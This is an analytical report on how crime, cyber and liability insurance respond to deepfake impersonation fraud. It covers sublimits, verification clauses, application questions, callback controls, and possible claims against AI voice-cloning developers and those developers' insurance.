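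Unless the policy makes the two covers mutually exclusive, a smaller cover should matter much less. In Door Systems, the court rejected the insurers' argument that applying the larger cover would make the smaller one superfluous, because one event can trigger two provisions. The exclusivity must also apply to the part of the cover that the insurer is relying on. That is why HSB lost this argument at an early stage, according to Insurance Law Alert's *Illinois Court Addresses Scope Of Coverage For Losses* (2025).

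But the wording of the larger cover can exclude the claim. In Mississippi Silicon v. Axis, the policyholder could recover only $100,000 under its social engineering cover because its $1 million computer transfer fraud cover required a transfer made without the policyholder's knowledge or consent. Three employees had authorized the payment, according to Hinshaw's *Fifth Circuit Affirms No Computer Transfer Fraud Coverage for Phishing Scam*.

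### Adding a cyber policy or an excess policy

Suppose the manufacturer also has the cyber cover that DeField and colleagues describe, with a $100,000 sublimit and a $1 million retention. It could collect $100,000 from that policy and $250,000 from the crime endorsement, for a total of $350,000. Each policy may have an "other insurance" clause, which governs how it pays when another policy covers the same loss. Each insurer might argue that the other should pay first. But $1.65 million would still be uninsured after both payments, so neither could easily argue that the manufacturer was collecting twice.

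On a smaller loss, the order of payment could decide whether the cyber insurer owes anything. If the manufacturer had lost $1.2 million and collected $250,000 from its crime insurer, it would have $950,000 of loss left. The cyber insurer would owe nothing if it counted only that amount toward the $1 million retention, but $100,000 if it counted the whole loss. A court would have good reason to reject a reading that subtracted the retention from the sublimit, because the cover could then never pay.

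Companies can buy an excess policy, which pays after the policy beneath it, but the usual kind may not cover losses above a sublimit. RealPage's excess insurer, Beazley, refused to pay because the primary insurer had not paid out its full limit. A manufacturer with $10 million of excess cover above its $5 million crime policy could therefore have $15 million of cover for hacking but only $250,000 for a deepfake call.

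To close that gap, the excess policy has to "drop down", or start paying where the sublimit ends. WTW's *Insurance Marketplace Realities 2026* (2025) lists several such products, including excess cover for social engineering alone and excess crime policies with a drop-down clause. It also mentions stand-alone social engineering policies and excess policies that combine cyber and crime cover. With $2 million of excess social engineering cover, the manufacturer would collect $250,000 from the endorsement and $1.7 million from the excess insurer, the same total as under computer fraud cover. On a $25 million loss, it would collect $2.25 million, or 9%.

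### Why insurers cap the cover

Claims are frequent. WTW's claims data, which Nitowski cites, suggest that theft and fraud by outsiders have overtaken those by employees in both number and cost. Woods reports that email compromise claims at Coalition became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Beazley's *The Latest Shifts* describes the frequency of crime losses as stabilizing while their size grows. It covers crime insurance generally, whereas Woods counts break-ins to email accounts under cyber policies.

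One employee's mistake can also cost the company any sum that employee has the power to send, whereas a burglar can take only what is in the safe. An insurer cannot easily judge that risk from outside, because staff may ignore a sound callback rule under pressure. SJ Computers' chief executive, for example, knew to call the supplier but paid without getting an answer. A cap limits the insurer's loss if it has misjudged the company's controls, and leaves the company with a strong reason to enforce them.

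Finally, DeField and colleagues say cyber policies have low sublimits and high retentions because cyber insurers expect crime insurance to pay first. Crime insurers, in turn, worry about what Nitowski calls cross-policy aggregation, where a single fraud can produce claims under both policies, and the same insurer may have sold both. These precautions are sensible for each insurer, but they can leave the customer with two policies that each cover only a small amount.

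### What the caps do to the market

Most directly, sublimits leave companies to bear most of a severe loss themselves, whether or not they planned to. The six losses in the New York indictment add up to about $32 million. If every victim had a $250,000 sublimit and no other cover, the insurers would owe at most $1.5 million, less than 5%. Even with $1 million sublimits, the companies would bear more than $26 million. Law360's *AI Executive Scam Case Highlights Cyber Coverage Limits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the case.

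Some companies respond by buying more cover. Nitowski reports that a growing number are seeking excess limits for social engineering alone, at competitive rates. Gilman, Macko and LaTorre of the broker Aon saw larger limits in some sectors in 2025, but for crime insurance as a whole. Nitowski's firm and Aon both earn money by placing insurance, and neither says how many clients bought the extra cover or what they paid.

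Sublimits also encourage lawsuits. A policyholder offered the smaller sum risks mainly its legal costs by suing for the larger one. For the manufacturer, the difference is $1.7 million, so even a one-in-five chance of winning is worth $340,000 before those costs. All the policyholders in the table sued for the larger sum and lost.

| Case | Loss claimed | Smaller limit offered | Larger limit sought |
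|---|---|---|---|
| Future Electronics | Nearly $2.7 million | $50,000 | $25 million |
| SJ Computers | $593,555 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Blue Compass | $1,251,068 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Door Systems | $234,580 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

Some of these lawsuits may still succeed. The claim against HSB survived its first test, and insurers may settle stronger claims before a judge rules. But SJ Computers and Blue Compass lost early because their policies had explicit wording, and as more insurers adopt such wording, fewer policyholders will have an argument worth paying a lawyer to make.

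The effect on prices is harder to establish. An insurer with a $250,000 cap pays the same whether a deepfake costs its customer $2 million or $25 million. It has reason to care how often these frauds succeed, but little reason to charge more because the largest losses are growing. Recent prices are at least consistent with this. Beazley reports rising losses per claim but mostly flat renewal prices in 2025, and Nitowski expected average rates to stay flat in 2026.

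Other explanations are just as plausible. WTW describes the business as profitable overall, with new insurers competing for it, and competition alone could hold prices down. Gilman and colleagues also wrote that they had "not seen many sizeable fund transfers", so underwriters may have had few severe losses to price. The insurers that sell excess social engineering cover do have to estimate the chance of a multimillion-dollar fraud. Their prices, which are not public, would be the best evidence of what insurers think deepfakes will cost.

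There is a good case for the caps. A small company can buy some protection without proving that its payment controls would stop a skilled impostor, and the insurer can offer it cheaply because no single mistake will cost more than the sublimit. In *Commercial Solutions*, a page from Insurance Business, Philippe Côté of the broker BFL says crime insurance is inexpensive and widely available even as losses from social engineering rise. If insurers had to offer the full policy limit whenever an employee was deceived, they would probably raise premiums or turn away the companies with the weakest controls.

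I find this persuasive for a business that never sends more than about $250,000 at once, but much less so for the manufacturer, where two employees could release $2 million in a morning. The manufacturer could have bought excess cover, but only if someone had compared the sublimit with the largest payment those two employees could make without the finance chief.

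## Meeting verification conditions and answering the application

Nobody at the manufacturer called the real finance chief before releasing the $2 million. Depending on the policy, the manufacturer could lose its $250,000 of social engineering cover as a result. If it made a false statement about callbacks on its insurance application, the insurer might cancel the whole policy, including the $5 million cover.

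### A missed check and a false answer

A verification condition applies to each payment. According to Ward and Smith, some social engineering endorsements pay only if the business called a known number before the transfer, or had two people authorize any transfer above a set amount. DeField and colleagues mention policies that require a separate call or email to confirm changed bank details.

Lawyers call such a requirement a condition precedent, so the insurer may owe nothing unless the business has met it. Phillips Lytle's *Lapse in security leads to lapse in coverage for disappearing diamond* (2025) explains that New York law treats these conditions as warranties. In New York, a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it materially increased the risk of loss, but skipping a callback almost always does.

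A missed callback may defeat only one kind of cover. In 2019 a federal judge in New Jersey considered a claim by The Children's Place, a clothing retailer, over a loss from intercepted and fraudulent emails. Jones Day's *Insurance Coverage for Social Engineering Crimes* (2019) reports that the retailer had no cover for "Fraudulently Induced Transfers" because it had not taken the precautions that part of the policy required. But the judge let its computer fraud claim continue. On that approach, the missing callback would not stop the manufacturer from claiming $1.95 million for computer fraud or funds transfer fraud, unless its policy applies the same condition to those covers.

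An answer on an application describes the business at the time it buys the policy. If the answer was false, and the truth would have changed the insurer's decision or its price, the insurer can often rescind the policy, treating it as if it had never existed. The insurer normally returns the premium, but the business loses all coverage under the policy. State laws differ on whether the insurer must also prove an intent to deceive. At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) goes further than many state laws allow, making "any misrepresentation, omission, concealment or otherwise" grounds for rescission.

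Insurers sometimes use this power. In 2022 Travelers sued to rescind the cyber policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics company, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code, at sign-in. The company agreed to the rescission.

The wording of an application question determines whether a missed callback makes the answer false. Hamilton's *Commercial Crime Application* (2026) asks whether the business has "a documented policy and written procedure" requiring employees to attempt a callback when a supplier's bank details change. A business with such a policy can truthfully say yes, even if an employee later ignores it. Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Supplemental Application* (2023) asks whether the business confirms "every request" to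 change a supplier's details, and whether it uses its procedures for authenticating transfer requests "without exception". A single skipped call before the application could make "yes" the wrong answer. The chief executive, chairman or general counsel has to sign that form, and may know the written rule better than the accounts department's actual practice.

Applications can also differ in what the signer promises. On Chubb's *The ForeFront Portfolio for Private Companies* (2024), the signatories declare that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge and belief, after reasonable inquiry. On Hamilton's application, the applicant "warrants" that the answers are true and complete. An honest mistake should be easier to defend under Chubb's wording.

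Both forms require the applicant to report material changes that occur before the policy starts. At-Bay's *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2026) asks whether the business's answers about network security or risk controls have changed. A business that stopped making callbacks halfway through the year should not copy last year's answers.

### What insurers ask

Insurers have asked about payment controls since they began selling this cover. Chubb required a supplemental application with its original endorsement and used the answers to underwrite and price the endorsement, according to IA Magazine's *Chubb's New Crime Coverage Offers Protection From Impostors*. AmTrust Financial's *Crime Insurance Application* (2022), which deals only with fraudulent impersonation, is a useful older form to compare with this year's.

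| Form | Callback when a supplier changes its bank details | Callback when an executive asks for a payment | Approval of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmTrust Financial, 2022 | Asks, using only a number supplied before the request | Asks, using a predetermined number | Different people start and approve payments; applicant states the amount that needs two |
| Intact Insurance, 2023 | Asks, for every request | Asks for procedures other than dual authorization, without specifying a callback | More than one person; applicant states any threshold |
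| Chubb, 2024 | Asks whether employees must attempt one, to a number on file | Does not ask | One employee enters each wire and two others approve it, including an executive |
| Hamilton, January 2026 | Same as Chubb | Does not ask | Same as Chubb |
| At-Bay, June 2026 (cyber) | Does not ask | Does not ask | At least two employees authorize and verify transfers over $25,000 |

The 2022 form fits the manufacturer's fraud better than either 2026 form. AmTrust asked whether the business verifies an executive's payment request by calling back on a predetermined number, and whether the next-level supervisor must approve it. Hamilton's callback question covers only suppliers, so a company could truthfully answer yes and still have no rule for a call from its own finance chief.

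Hamilton's question about approvals, however, is stricter than AmTrust's. It applies to payments of any amount and requires two approvers besides the person who enters the payment. At the manufacturer, one employee enters a payment and one colleague releases it, so the company would have to answer no. Hamilton might then charge a higher premium or refuse to offer the cover, but a false yes would put the whole policy at risk. At-Bay's question is harder for the manufacturer to answer. Two employees handle each large payment, but if the second merely accepts what the first says, it is doubtful that both have "verified" it.

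None of the five forms includes a question about how the business handles a suspected voice clone or a faked video meeting. An older form, Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Supplemental Application (Financial Institutions)* (2020), lists callbacks, email authorization and "voice recognition software" as ways to authenticate clients, but a good voice clone might now get past that software.

Brokers and lawyers have described more change than these forms show. After the Hong Kong fraud on Arup, *Deepfake Claims Create a New Lens for Underwriting* (Wilson, 2024) predicted that underwriters would focus on employee training and verification at coming renewals, but AmTrust had already asked about both in 2022. Lion Specialty's *What Happens When Bad Guys DeepFake Your CEO?* asserts that underwriters are already pricing the risk of deepfakes. Kennedys wrote more cautiously in February 2026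 that underwriters "may increasingly" consider how a business verifies executives' identities and whether it can detect deepfakes. Underwriters may well ask about these controls in meetings or separate questionnaires instead of on the forms.

Maher, an interviewee in Insurance Business' *AI deepfakes are reshaping cyber risk*, warns against using each new threat "as a reason to ask more underwriting questions up front". This is reasonable for deepfakes, since a callback to a number on file works whether the voice was cloned or imitated. Hamilton could improve its form more by extending the callback question to executives than by adding a question about AI.

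### Which checks a deepfake defeats

A deepfake defeats any check that depends on recognizing the person. Travelers warns that cloned voices and faces make it harder to rely on tone, familiarity or appearance. Joining a video meeting is no better if the criminal supplied the link. Resilience, a cyber insurer, points out that the video call in the Hong Kong fraud took place because the employee was suspicious of the original request. It adds that the call would probably have been enough before generative AI.

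Calling a number supplied with the request fails too. Travelers (2024) explains that fraudsters change the phone number in an email's signature block so that the callback reaches them. Apache and The Brick both called numbers the criminals had provided and reached strangers claiming to work for a supplier. A criminal who answers with a cloned voice can instead sound like someone the employee has known for years.

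Emailing an address already on file is a stronger check than replying to the suspicious message, but it fails if the criminal has taken over the real account. AIG's *Social Engineering Fraud Supplemental Questionnaire*, a Hong Kong form, accepts either a callback or an email to the contact details on file. In the fraud on the Illinois Office of the Special Deputy Receiver, the criminal used the finance chief's real account to answer the staff's questions, so an email check would have made the fraudulent request look genuine.

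Calling a number on file is a much stronger check because the criminal usually doesn't control that line. When a request supposedly comes from an officer of the company, Brown & Brown's *The Ins and Outs of Social Engineering Coverage* describes the check as simply an internal call to that officer. The call would have taken the manufacturer's employee a minute or two and would probably have saved the $2 million.

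But calling the number on file does not help if a criminal has already changed it. A criminal posing as a supplier can ask the business to update the phone number in March and the bank account in April. Intact therefore asks whether the business confirms changes to phone numbers and other contact details as carefully as changes to account numbers. A criminal may also hijack the phone line, although that takes more work than putting a false number in an email.

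The business must also speak to the right person at the supplier. J.P. Morgan advises confirming with whoever is personally accountable for the change, not just any employee. If the business calls a clerk, the clerk might email the supplier's finance chief to ask whether the change is real, and criminals who control the finance chief's email can reply that it is. Specialty Program Group's *Social Engineering Fraud Coverage Supplemental Application* instead asks whether the business confirms a change with someone other than the person who sent the request. That protects against a dishonest employee at the supplier, but it is the wrong rule for an order from the finance chief, the one person certain to know whether it is genuine.

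A second approver helps only if that person checks something the first did not. The manufacturer's colleague relied on the employee's account of the meeting. At Star Title, according to the Eleventh Circuit, the second employee compared the wire instructions on paper with those in the company's software. The criminals had supplied the instructions, so the two versions matched. Citi's *AI Deepfake Anatomy of An Attack* recommends that no individual have sole payment authority and that the business verify requests through a separate channel. The manufacturer lost the money because it had a second person approve the payment but did not verify the request separately.

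The second approver should therefore get the request and supporting documents directly, and either call the executive or see a record of the first employee's call. J.P. Morgan advises never assuming that a colleague made the callback. The executive approval that Chubb and Hamilton ask about would be a good defense if the real finance chief had to release the payment from a personal login, because copying the chief's face does not give a criminal access to that login.

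### Could the video call count as verification?

Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Endorsement* (2020) provides a real clause for testing the manufacturer's video call. It replaces the insuring agreement in Intact's crime form with one that pays only if someone on staff "verified" the request through a "pre-arranged callback or other established verification procedure" before the money was sent. The business must document the verification and include a recording or other evidence of it in its proof of loss.

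The manufacturer made no callback, so it would have to argue that the video meeting was an "other established verification procedure". Its employee regarded the meeting as confirmation, but the impostor first ordered the payment during that meeting, so the employee was receiving the instruction rather than verifying it. The bank details arrived afterward, and nobody checked them. The manufacturer also doesn't seem to have had an established procedure for confirming executives' requests by video. The meeting log would also hurt its claim, because it shows a guest from an outside account.

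The colleague's approval from a separate login was an established procedure, but probably not a verification procedure. On its application, Intact asks for ways to authenticate transfer requests "other than dual authorization requirements", which suggests that it distinguishes approval from authentication. The manufacturer would probably collect nothing under this clause.

The manufacturer would have a good case if the facts were slightly different. Suppose it had a written rule that employees must confirm any large payment in a video meeting with the executive who requested it. The criminal emails the amount and account number, the employee follows the rule, and the fake finance chief confirms both on screen. The employee records the confirmation in the payment file before releasing the money.

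The condition is better read as requiring the employee to carry out the procedure, even if the criminal defeats it. Intact could argue that the employee never "verified" the instruction because it was false, but that reading would leave almost nothing to insure, since every loss under this cover involves a false instruction that an employee believed. Intact could also object that a meeting arranged by the person under suspicion is not a verification procedure. That is sensible as a matter of security, but the clause does not specify who must arrange the check, and a court should resolve real doubt in the policyholder's favor. A business could therefore meet this condition with a check that a deepfake easily defeats.

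The standard Insurance Services Office form of 2022 requires a reasonable effort to verify the request by a means other than email. A video meeting is not email, so the manufacturer has a somewhat better argument here, but it still has to explain how the meeting could verify an order first given in that same meeting. If the employee had received the order by email and asked for the meeting because of doubts, the main question would be whether the effort was reasonable. An insurer would argue that after the widely reported fraud on Arup, a large company should know not to rely on a familiar face.

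Illinois Union's clause in the Star Title case required the policyholder to verify the request "in accordance with Your internal procedures". Star Title had followed its two-person protocol, but it admitted that it had no policy of calling lenders to check wire instructions. The trial judge found that Star Title had not tried to verify the request. The Eleventh Circuit decided the appeal on other grounds and did not rule on verification.

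Star Title's position was stronger than the trial judge's brief finding suggests. An insurer that wants a callback can write one into the policy, as Intact did. If the policy refers to the business's own procedures, a business that followed them can argue that it met the condition. But the clause requires the procedures to verify the request's *authenticity*, and comparing two copies of the criminals' instructions doesn't do that. Such a clause can also penalize a careful business, because a company whose procedures require three checks violates them if it makes only two.

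### Whether to accept a verification clause

Insurers have good reason for these clauses, because a callback costs almost nothing and stops most impersonation frauds, and a business with full cover has less reason to insist on one. If a company with the manufacturer's $50,000 retention loses $200,000, the insurer pays $150,000 for a mistake that a short telephone call would have prevented. Other customers eventually pay for such mistakes through their premiums.

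This argument weakens as the payment grows. On a $2 million loss, the $250,000 sublimit already leaves the manufacturer with $1.75 million uninsured. If that risk does not persuade it to make the call, the threat of losing another $250,000 probably won't either.

Keilty, head of management liability at the broker New Dawn Risk, calls verification sensible and advises clients always to do it, but also to "steer clear of policies bearing this wording". The advice is consistent, because a business should make the verification call to avoid losing money and also buy insurance that still pays when an employee forgets to call.

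*Call Me Maybe*, by the law firm Lowenstein, is more critical. It says verification clauses quietly withdraw cover that insurers still charge for, and argues that insurers should openly exclude these losses and lower the premium. It also warns that an employee who asks for proof in a second email may not satisfy a clause that requires a different method of communication. Lowenstein advises businesses in disputes with their insurers, so it has an interest in this argument.

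"Withdrawal" is too strong for most of the wordings, but the strict ones have a serious problem. A business that makes the callback for 99 payments out of 100 might reasonably buy insurance for the one it misses. But a proper callback would expose most frauds, so the frauds that succeed are concentrated among the missed calls, where the insurer owes nothing under a strict wording. The policy then mainly covers the unusual fraud that gets past a real callback, such as one using a hijacked telephone line.

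Documentation requirements narrow the cover further. An employee might make the verification call, reach the wrong person and fail to record the call. Fraudsters who say a payment is for a secret acquisition also discourage employees from keeping the records the insurer will later want.

Keilty's advice therefore makes sense for a business that can find comparable cover without the clause. If it can't, a clause that requires a "reasonable effort" is safer than one that requires the business to have "verified" the request. SJ Computers' chief executive, who called the supplier and left a voicemail before paying, could argue that he had made an effort, but hardly that he had verified the request. It would also help if the clause applied only above a minimum amount, so that a missed call on a small payment did not forfeit cover. Whatever the business negotiates, its own procedure should require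 a completed callback.

### Do the questions change what businesses do?

There is plenty of evidence that insurers ask about callbacks and approvals, but much less that businesses change their habits or lose less money as a result.

PaymentWorks' *Social Engineering Fraud Never Sleeps* gives the most direct account of how insured companies behave. Chubb hoped that the cover would lead clients to fix their payment processes but saw "the exact opposite". Clients wanted to pay quickly and kept sending bank details over unsecured email. The account is anecdotal, and it suits the marketing of PaymentWorks, which sells software for verifying suppliers. It does show that PaymentWorks, which sells controls with Chubb, did not think insurance alone had led clients to adopt them. PaymentWorks also says that a typical mid-sized company has 10,000 suppliers, which helps explain why staff find it hard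 to call about every change in bank details.

Chubb now offers its larger crime policyholders access to PaymentWorks' identity platform at a reduced price, citing deepfakes as one reason. The platform could prevent more fraud than a question on an application form, because software can hold a payment until someone has verified the recipient, whatever the employee believes about the caller. It would have helped the manufacturer only if every new recipient had to be verified through it, including the supposed seller in a secret acquisition. Chubb has not published how many customers use the service or whether they lose less. Even if they do lose less, that might be because careful businesses are more likely to sign up.

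Multi-factor authentication is the usual example of insurers changing security practice. Cyber insurers began to insist on it around 2021, after heavy ransomware losses, and four of the five forms in the table include a question about it. Many more businesses use it now. Insurers probably deserve some of the credit, but software companies and regulators were pushing for it then too, and the ransomware attacks were a strong incentive.

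The example is also a poor guide to callbacks. A business can turn on multi-factor authentication for all its staff and prove it from its system settings, but a callback depends on a person choosing to make it each time, often while someone who appears to be the boss is demanding speed. Multi-factor authentication also would not have stopped the manufacturer's fraud, because the criminals never needed to log in.

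Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers can act as private regulators. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate better than governments, while Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz emphasize that insurers' incentives and abilities are often limited. Abraham and Schwarcz's account seems to fit deepfake fraud better. Insurers have little claims history to show which controls work, a $250,000 cap limits what they save by preventing a $2 million fraud, and an insurer that demands too much may lose the customer to a less demanding competitor.

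Claims data do not establish whether the controls reduce losses. Coalition's email compromise claims and the losses reported to the FBI both rose in 2025, more than a decade after Chubb's first questionnaire, but losses could have risen faster without the controls. A fair test would compare total losses at similar businesses, only some of which had to adopt callbacks to get insurance.

Paid claims would be a particularly misleading measure. An insurer that adds a callback condition and refuses every claim where nobody made the call will pay less even if criminals steal as much as before.

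## Claims against the AI developer and the developer's own insurance

The manufacturer lost $2 million and may collect only $250,000 from its insurer. The criminals are out of reach, so the company whose software cloned the finance chief's voice may be the only possible defendant with money.

### Who would sue and who would keep the money

The manufacturer could sue the AI developer. After paying the manufacturer's claim, its crime insurer could also sue through subrogation, the right of an insurer to recover a loss it has paid from whoever caused it. The insurer gets only the rights the manufacturer had, so any defense that works against the manufacturer also works against the insurer.

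An insurer that pays only the sublimit has little reason to sue the developer. Recoveries usually go first to the part of the loss above the limit, so an insurer that had paid $250,000 would get nothing from the developer until the manufacturer had received $1.7 million. An insurer that had paid $1.95 million under the computer fraud cover would keep the first $1.95 million recovered. The manufacturer would therefore probably have to pay for the lawsuit itself if only the sublimit applied, which is when it most needs the money. It should still ask its insurer before settling with a developer, because crime policies usually forbid a business to give up rights that the insurer could use.

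### Obstacles to recovery

The victim first has to identify the tool. This was possible after a fake call in President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the January 2024 primary. Pindrop, a voice security company, cleaned up a recording of the call, and software from the voice company ElevenLabs rated it an 84% match with ElevenLabs' own technology, according to Fortune (2024). ElevenLabs banned the account responsible. It still offers its classifier to the public, but the tool identifies only ElevenLabs audio. The manufacturer has no recording to test, so its claim probably can't proceed unless the police find the software on a seized computer.

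A victim that can identify the developer must next show that the developer owed it a duty of care. American law generally doesn't require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime. In Huggins v. Citibank (2003), a man sued banks for issuing credit cards in his name to an impostor without proper checks. South Carolina's highest court refused to recognize a claim for "negligent enablement of imposter fraud" because he was not the banks' customer. The manufacturer may likewise have no relationship with the company that cloned its finance chief's voice.

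The victim's best answer is that the developer designed an unsafe product. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which students at UCLA's law school prepared, makes this argument about the voice company Speechify. It alleges that users need only an email address to open an account and can clone a voice from as little as five seconds of audio. Speechify asks users to read a set script, but according to the complaint it accepts any words, or an uploaded recording. Users then tick a box to confirm that they have the right to use the voice. Testers had the software read out known scams, including a boss's urgent request for gift cards.

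The complaint relies partly on Lemmon v. Snap (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. Lemmon helps against a defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Speechify could argue that the user wrote the script. The complaint argues that the speech did not exist until Speechify's model generated it. I find that persuasive for a voice clone, because the employee obeys the script only when it comes in the boss's voice. But Lemmon arose from a fatal crash, so it does little to establish a duty to protect a stranger from financial loss.

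A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A court that required voice companies to guard against impersonation would therefore be very unlikely to excuse them because a criminal impersonated someone. The developer would have stronger arguments that the criminal could have used another tool, or that the manufacturer should have called its finance chief. If the manufacturer was partly at fault, many states would reduce its damages by its share of the fault, and many would award it nothing if that share was more than half.

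An insurer suing the developer by subrogation might also have to explain its earlier argument. If it had resisted the computer fraud claim by arguing that two employees' acts came between the deception and the loss, it would have to argue that the developer's carelessness caused the loss despite those acts. The positions are compatible, because "direct" in a policy can mean something stricter than causation in injury law, but the developer's lawyers would certainly quote the earlier argument.

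The manufacturer also lost only money. Courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes no injury or property damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused on that ground to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover their lost income from the gas company. Some states make exceptions, usually where the two sides had a special relationship, so the victim would again have to show that the developer owed it a duty.

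A claim that the developer knowingly helped the fraud would avoid this rule, but it is harder to prove. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organization the same services as everyone else. That case concerned a federal terrorism statute, but the Court drew on general principles that a developer could cite. A developer would be much more exposed if it had left open an account that someone had reported for cloning executives' voices.

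Being the developer's customer could make the manufacturer's position worse. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. If the manufacturer paid $60,000 a year for the developer's chatbot, a broad cap could reduce a $2 million claim to $60,000. The manufacturer would argue that its loss came from another customer's use of a different product and was unrelated to the chatbot contract. That argument is more likely to succeed if the cap covers claims "arising from this agreement" than if it covers all claims "relating to the services". A valid cap would also bind the crime insurer.

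### Lawsuits and rules so far

No defrauded business appears to have sued a voice or video generation company over impersonation fraud, and no such settlement is public. Lawyers have shown some interest in bringing these claims. *Can victims sue for AI voice cloning scams?*, a web page from the plaintiffs' firm Ben Crump Law, offers free consultations to people who have lost money.

The known lawsuits come from people who say that companies took their voices. Two voice actors sued Lovo after discovering that it was selling clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025). Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) is a proposed class action against ElevenLabs, brought in Illinois by seven journalists, narrators and other voice professionals. These plaintiffs avoid most of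 the obstacles above because they are suing over what the company itself did with their recordings, but a win for them would not establish that a company owes anything to the target of a scam.

Regulators have mostly pursued parties other than the AI developers. After the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million, and the telephone company that carried it paid $1 million to settle. Neither penalty was against ElevenLabs. The Speechify complaint asks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate, but neither the FTC nor any state has announced a case in response. States are willing to use consumer protection law against AI developers, and eight of them used it to sue OpenAI in October 2026. But that lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's chatbot hurt children and deceived adults (WDBO's *States sue AI giant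 OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026)), which is different from supplying tools to impostors.

The FTC came close to adopting a rule on suppliers. In March 2024 it banned the impersonation of governments and businesses, and proposed making it illegal to provide goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone would use them for impersonation fraud. The law firm Wiley describes the proposal in *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation-Fraud Rulemaking*. The "reason to know" standard mattered most because it could have covered a developer that ignored obvious signs of misuse.

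The Consumer Technology Association objected, asking whether the provision would force companies to police their products and discourage new ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's view that existing law forbids supplying the means of deception. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the provision "at this time" (Federal Register, 2024). The Speechify complaint of July 2026 relies on the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which suggests that the FTC had not revived the proposal by then.

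Even if the FTC had adopted the rule, the manufacturer could not have sued under it, because only the government enforces FTC rules. The manufacturer would have had to use the rule as evidence of what a careful developer does, or sue under a state consumer law that is open to businesses. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 makes some suppliers liable for tools whose primary purpose is to imitate people without permission. But it protects the person imitated, and the developer of a general voice service would say that the service's primary purpose is lawful.

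### Which of the developer's policies might respond

Even if the manufacturer overcomes these obstacles and has a plausible claim, the developer's crime policy would not pay it, because the developer itself has lost nothing.

Technology errors and omissions insurance fits best. It covers a technology company when a mistake in its product or service costs someone else money, even without injury or property damage. The manufacturer would say that the developer negligently failed to check who was cloning whose voice. Testudo, a new insurer of AI liability, doesn't yet cover companies that develop or sell generative AI, because it says technology errors and omissions policies already cover them (Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). That may be too optimistic, since Fenwick reports that some insurers now decline to cover liability for what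 AI systems generate.

The victim's choice of legal claim can affect whether the developer's insurance pays. Errors and omissions policies usually exclude the policyholder's own deliberate wrongdoing, often only after a court has made a final finding of it. A victim might allege that the developer knowingly assisted the fraud, to get around the rule on purely financial loss. If it proves that allegation, it may lose access to the insurance. Most plaintiffs' lawyers would plead negligence as well.

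The developer's cyber policy is less likely to cover the claim. Its liability cover typically applies to claims arising from a security failure or a privacy breach, and here nobody broke into the developer's systems; the software produced what a paying user requested. If the criminal had used a stolen account, the victim could at least allege a security failure. Many insurers combine cyber cover with technology errors and omissions cover in a single policy, so a developer should check the insuring agreements before assuming that its cyber policy doesn't apply.

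General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a group of wrongs that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. The standard form defines property damage as harm to tangible property or the loss of its use, so money wired out of a bank account is unlikely to qualify. The finance chief could sue over the use of the cloned voice as an invasion of privacy, and the policy is more likely to cover that claim than the manufacturer's.

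In February 2026, ElevenLabs announced a newer kind of policy, for AI agents that talk to customers on a company's behalf. The insurer's certification partner ran 5,835 tests on the agents first. ElevenLabs' example of an insured risk is an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. The announcement does not mention fraud by people who use the company's voice-cloning tools, so it is not evidence that the policy covers such fraud.

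### The AI exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office introduced three optional endorsements that exclude claims "arising out of" generative AI from general liability cover. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces their wording.

| Form | Cover it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
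| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, audio or video. A voice-cloning model clearly fits this definition. The forms do not specify whose AI it must be, so an insurer could cite them even when an outsider used the software.

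These endorsements make little difference to the manufacturer's claim against the developer, since general liability insurance probably would not have paid it anyway. They matter more to people whose voices a company has copied. In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court held that an insurer had to defend a tanning salon under this kind of insurance against a claim that the salon had mishandled a customer's fingerprints. The ElevenLabs plaintiffs are also suing over biometric data, but a developer whose policy includes CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would have much more trouble getting its insurer to defend such a case.

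Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance and errors and omissions insurance. It defines AI broadly enough to include systems that only make predictions or recommendations, according to Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026). It applies to the use or development of AI "by any person or entity". On a voice company's errors and omissions policy, it would remove the cover most likely to pay a fraud victim, and probably most of the policy's other cover, so a developer would have little reason to buy it. Rough Notes names AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE as other insurers that have developed restrictions on AI claims.

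One reason for these exclusions is that a single developer's mistake, such as a weak consent check in a popular voice service, could produce thousands of claims at once. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) cites an executive at the broker Aon who said the insurance industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

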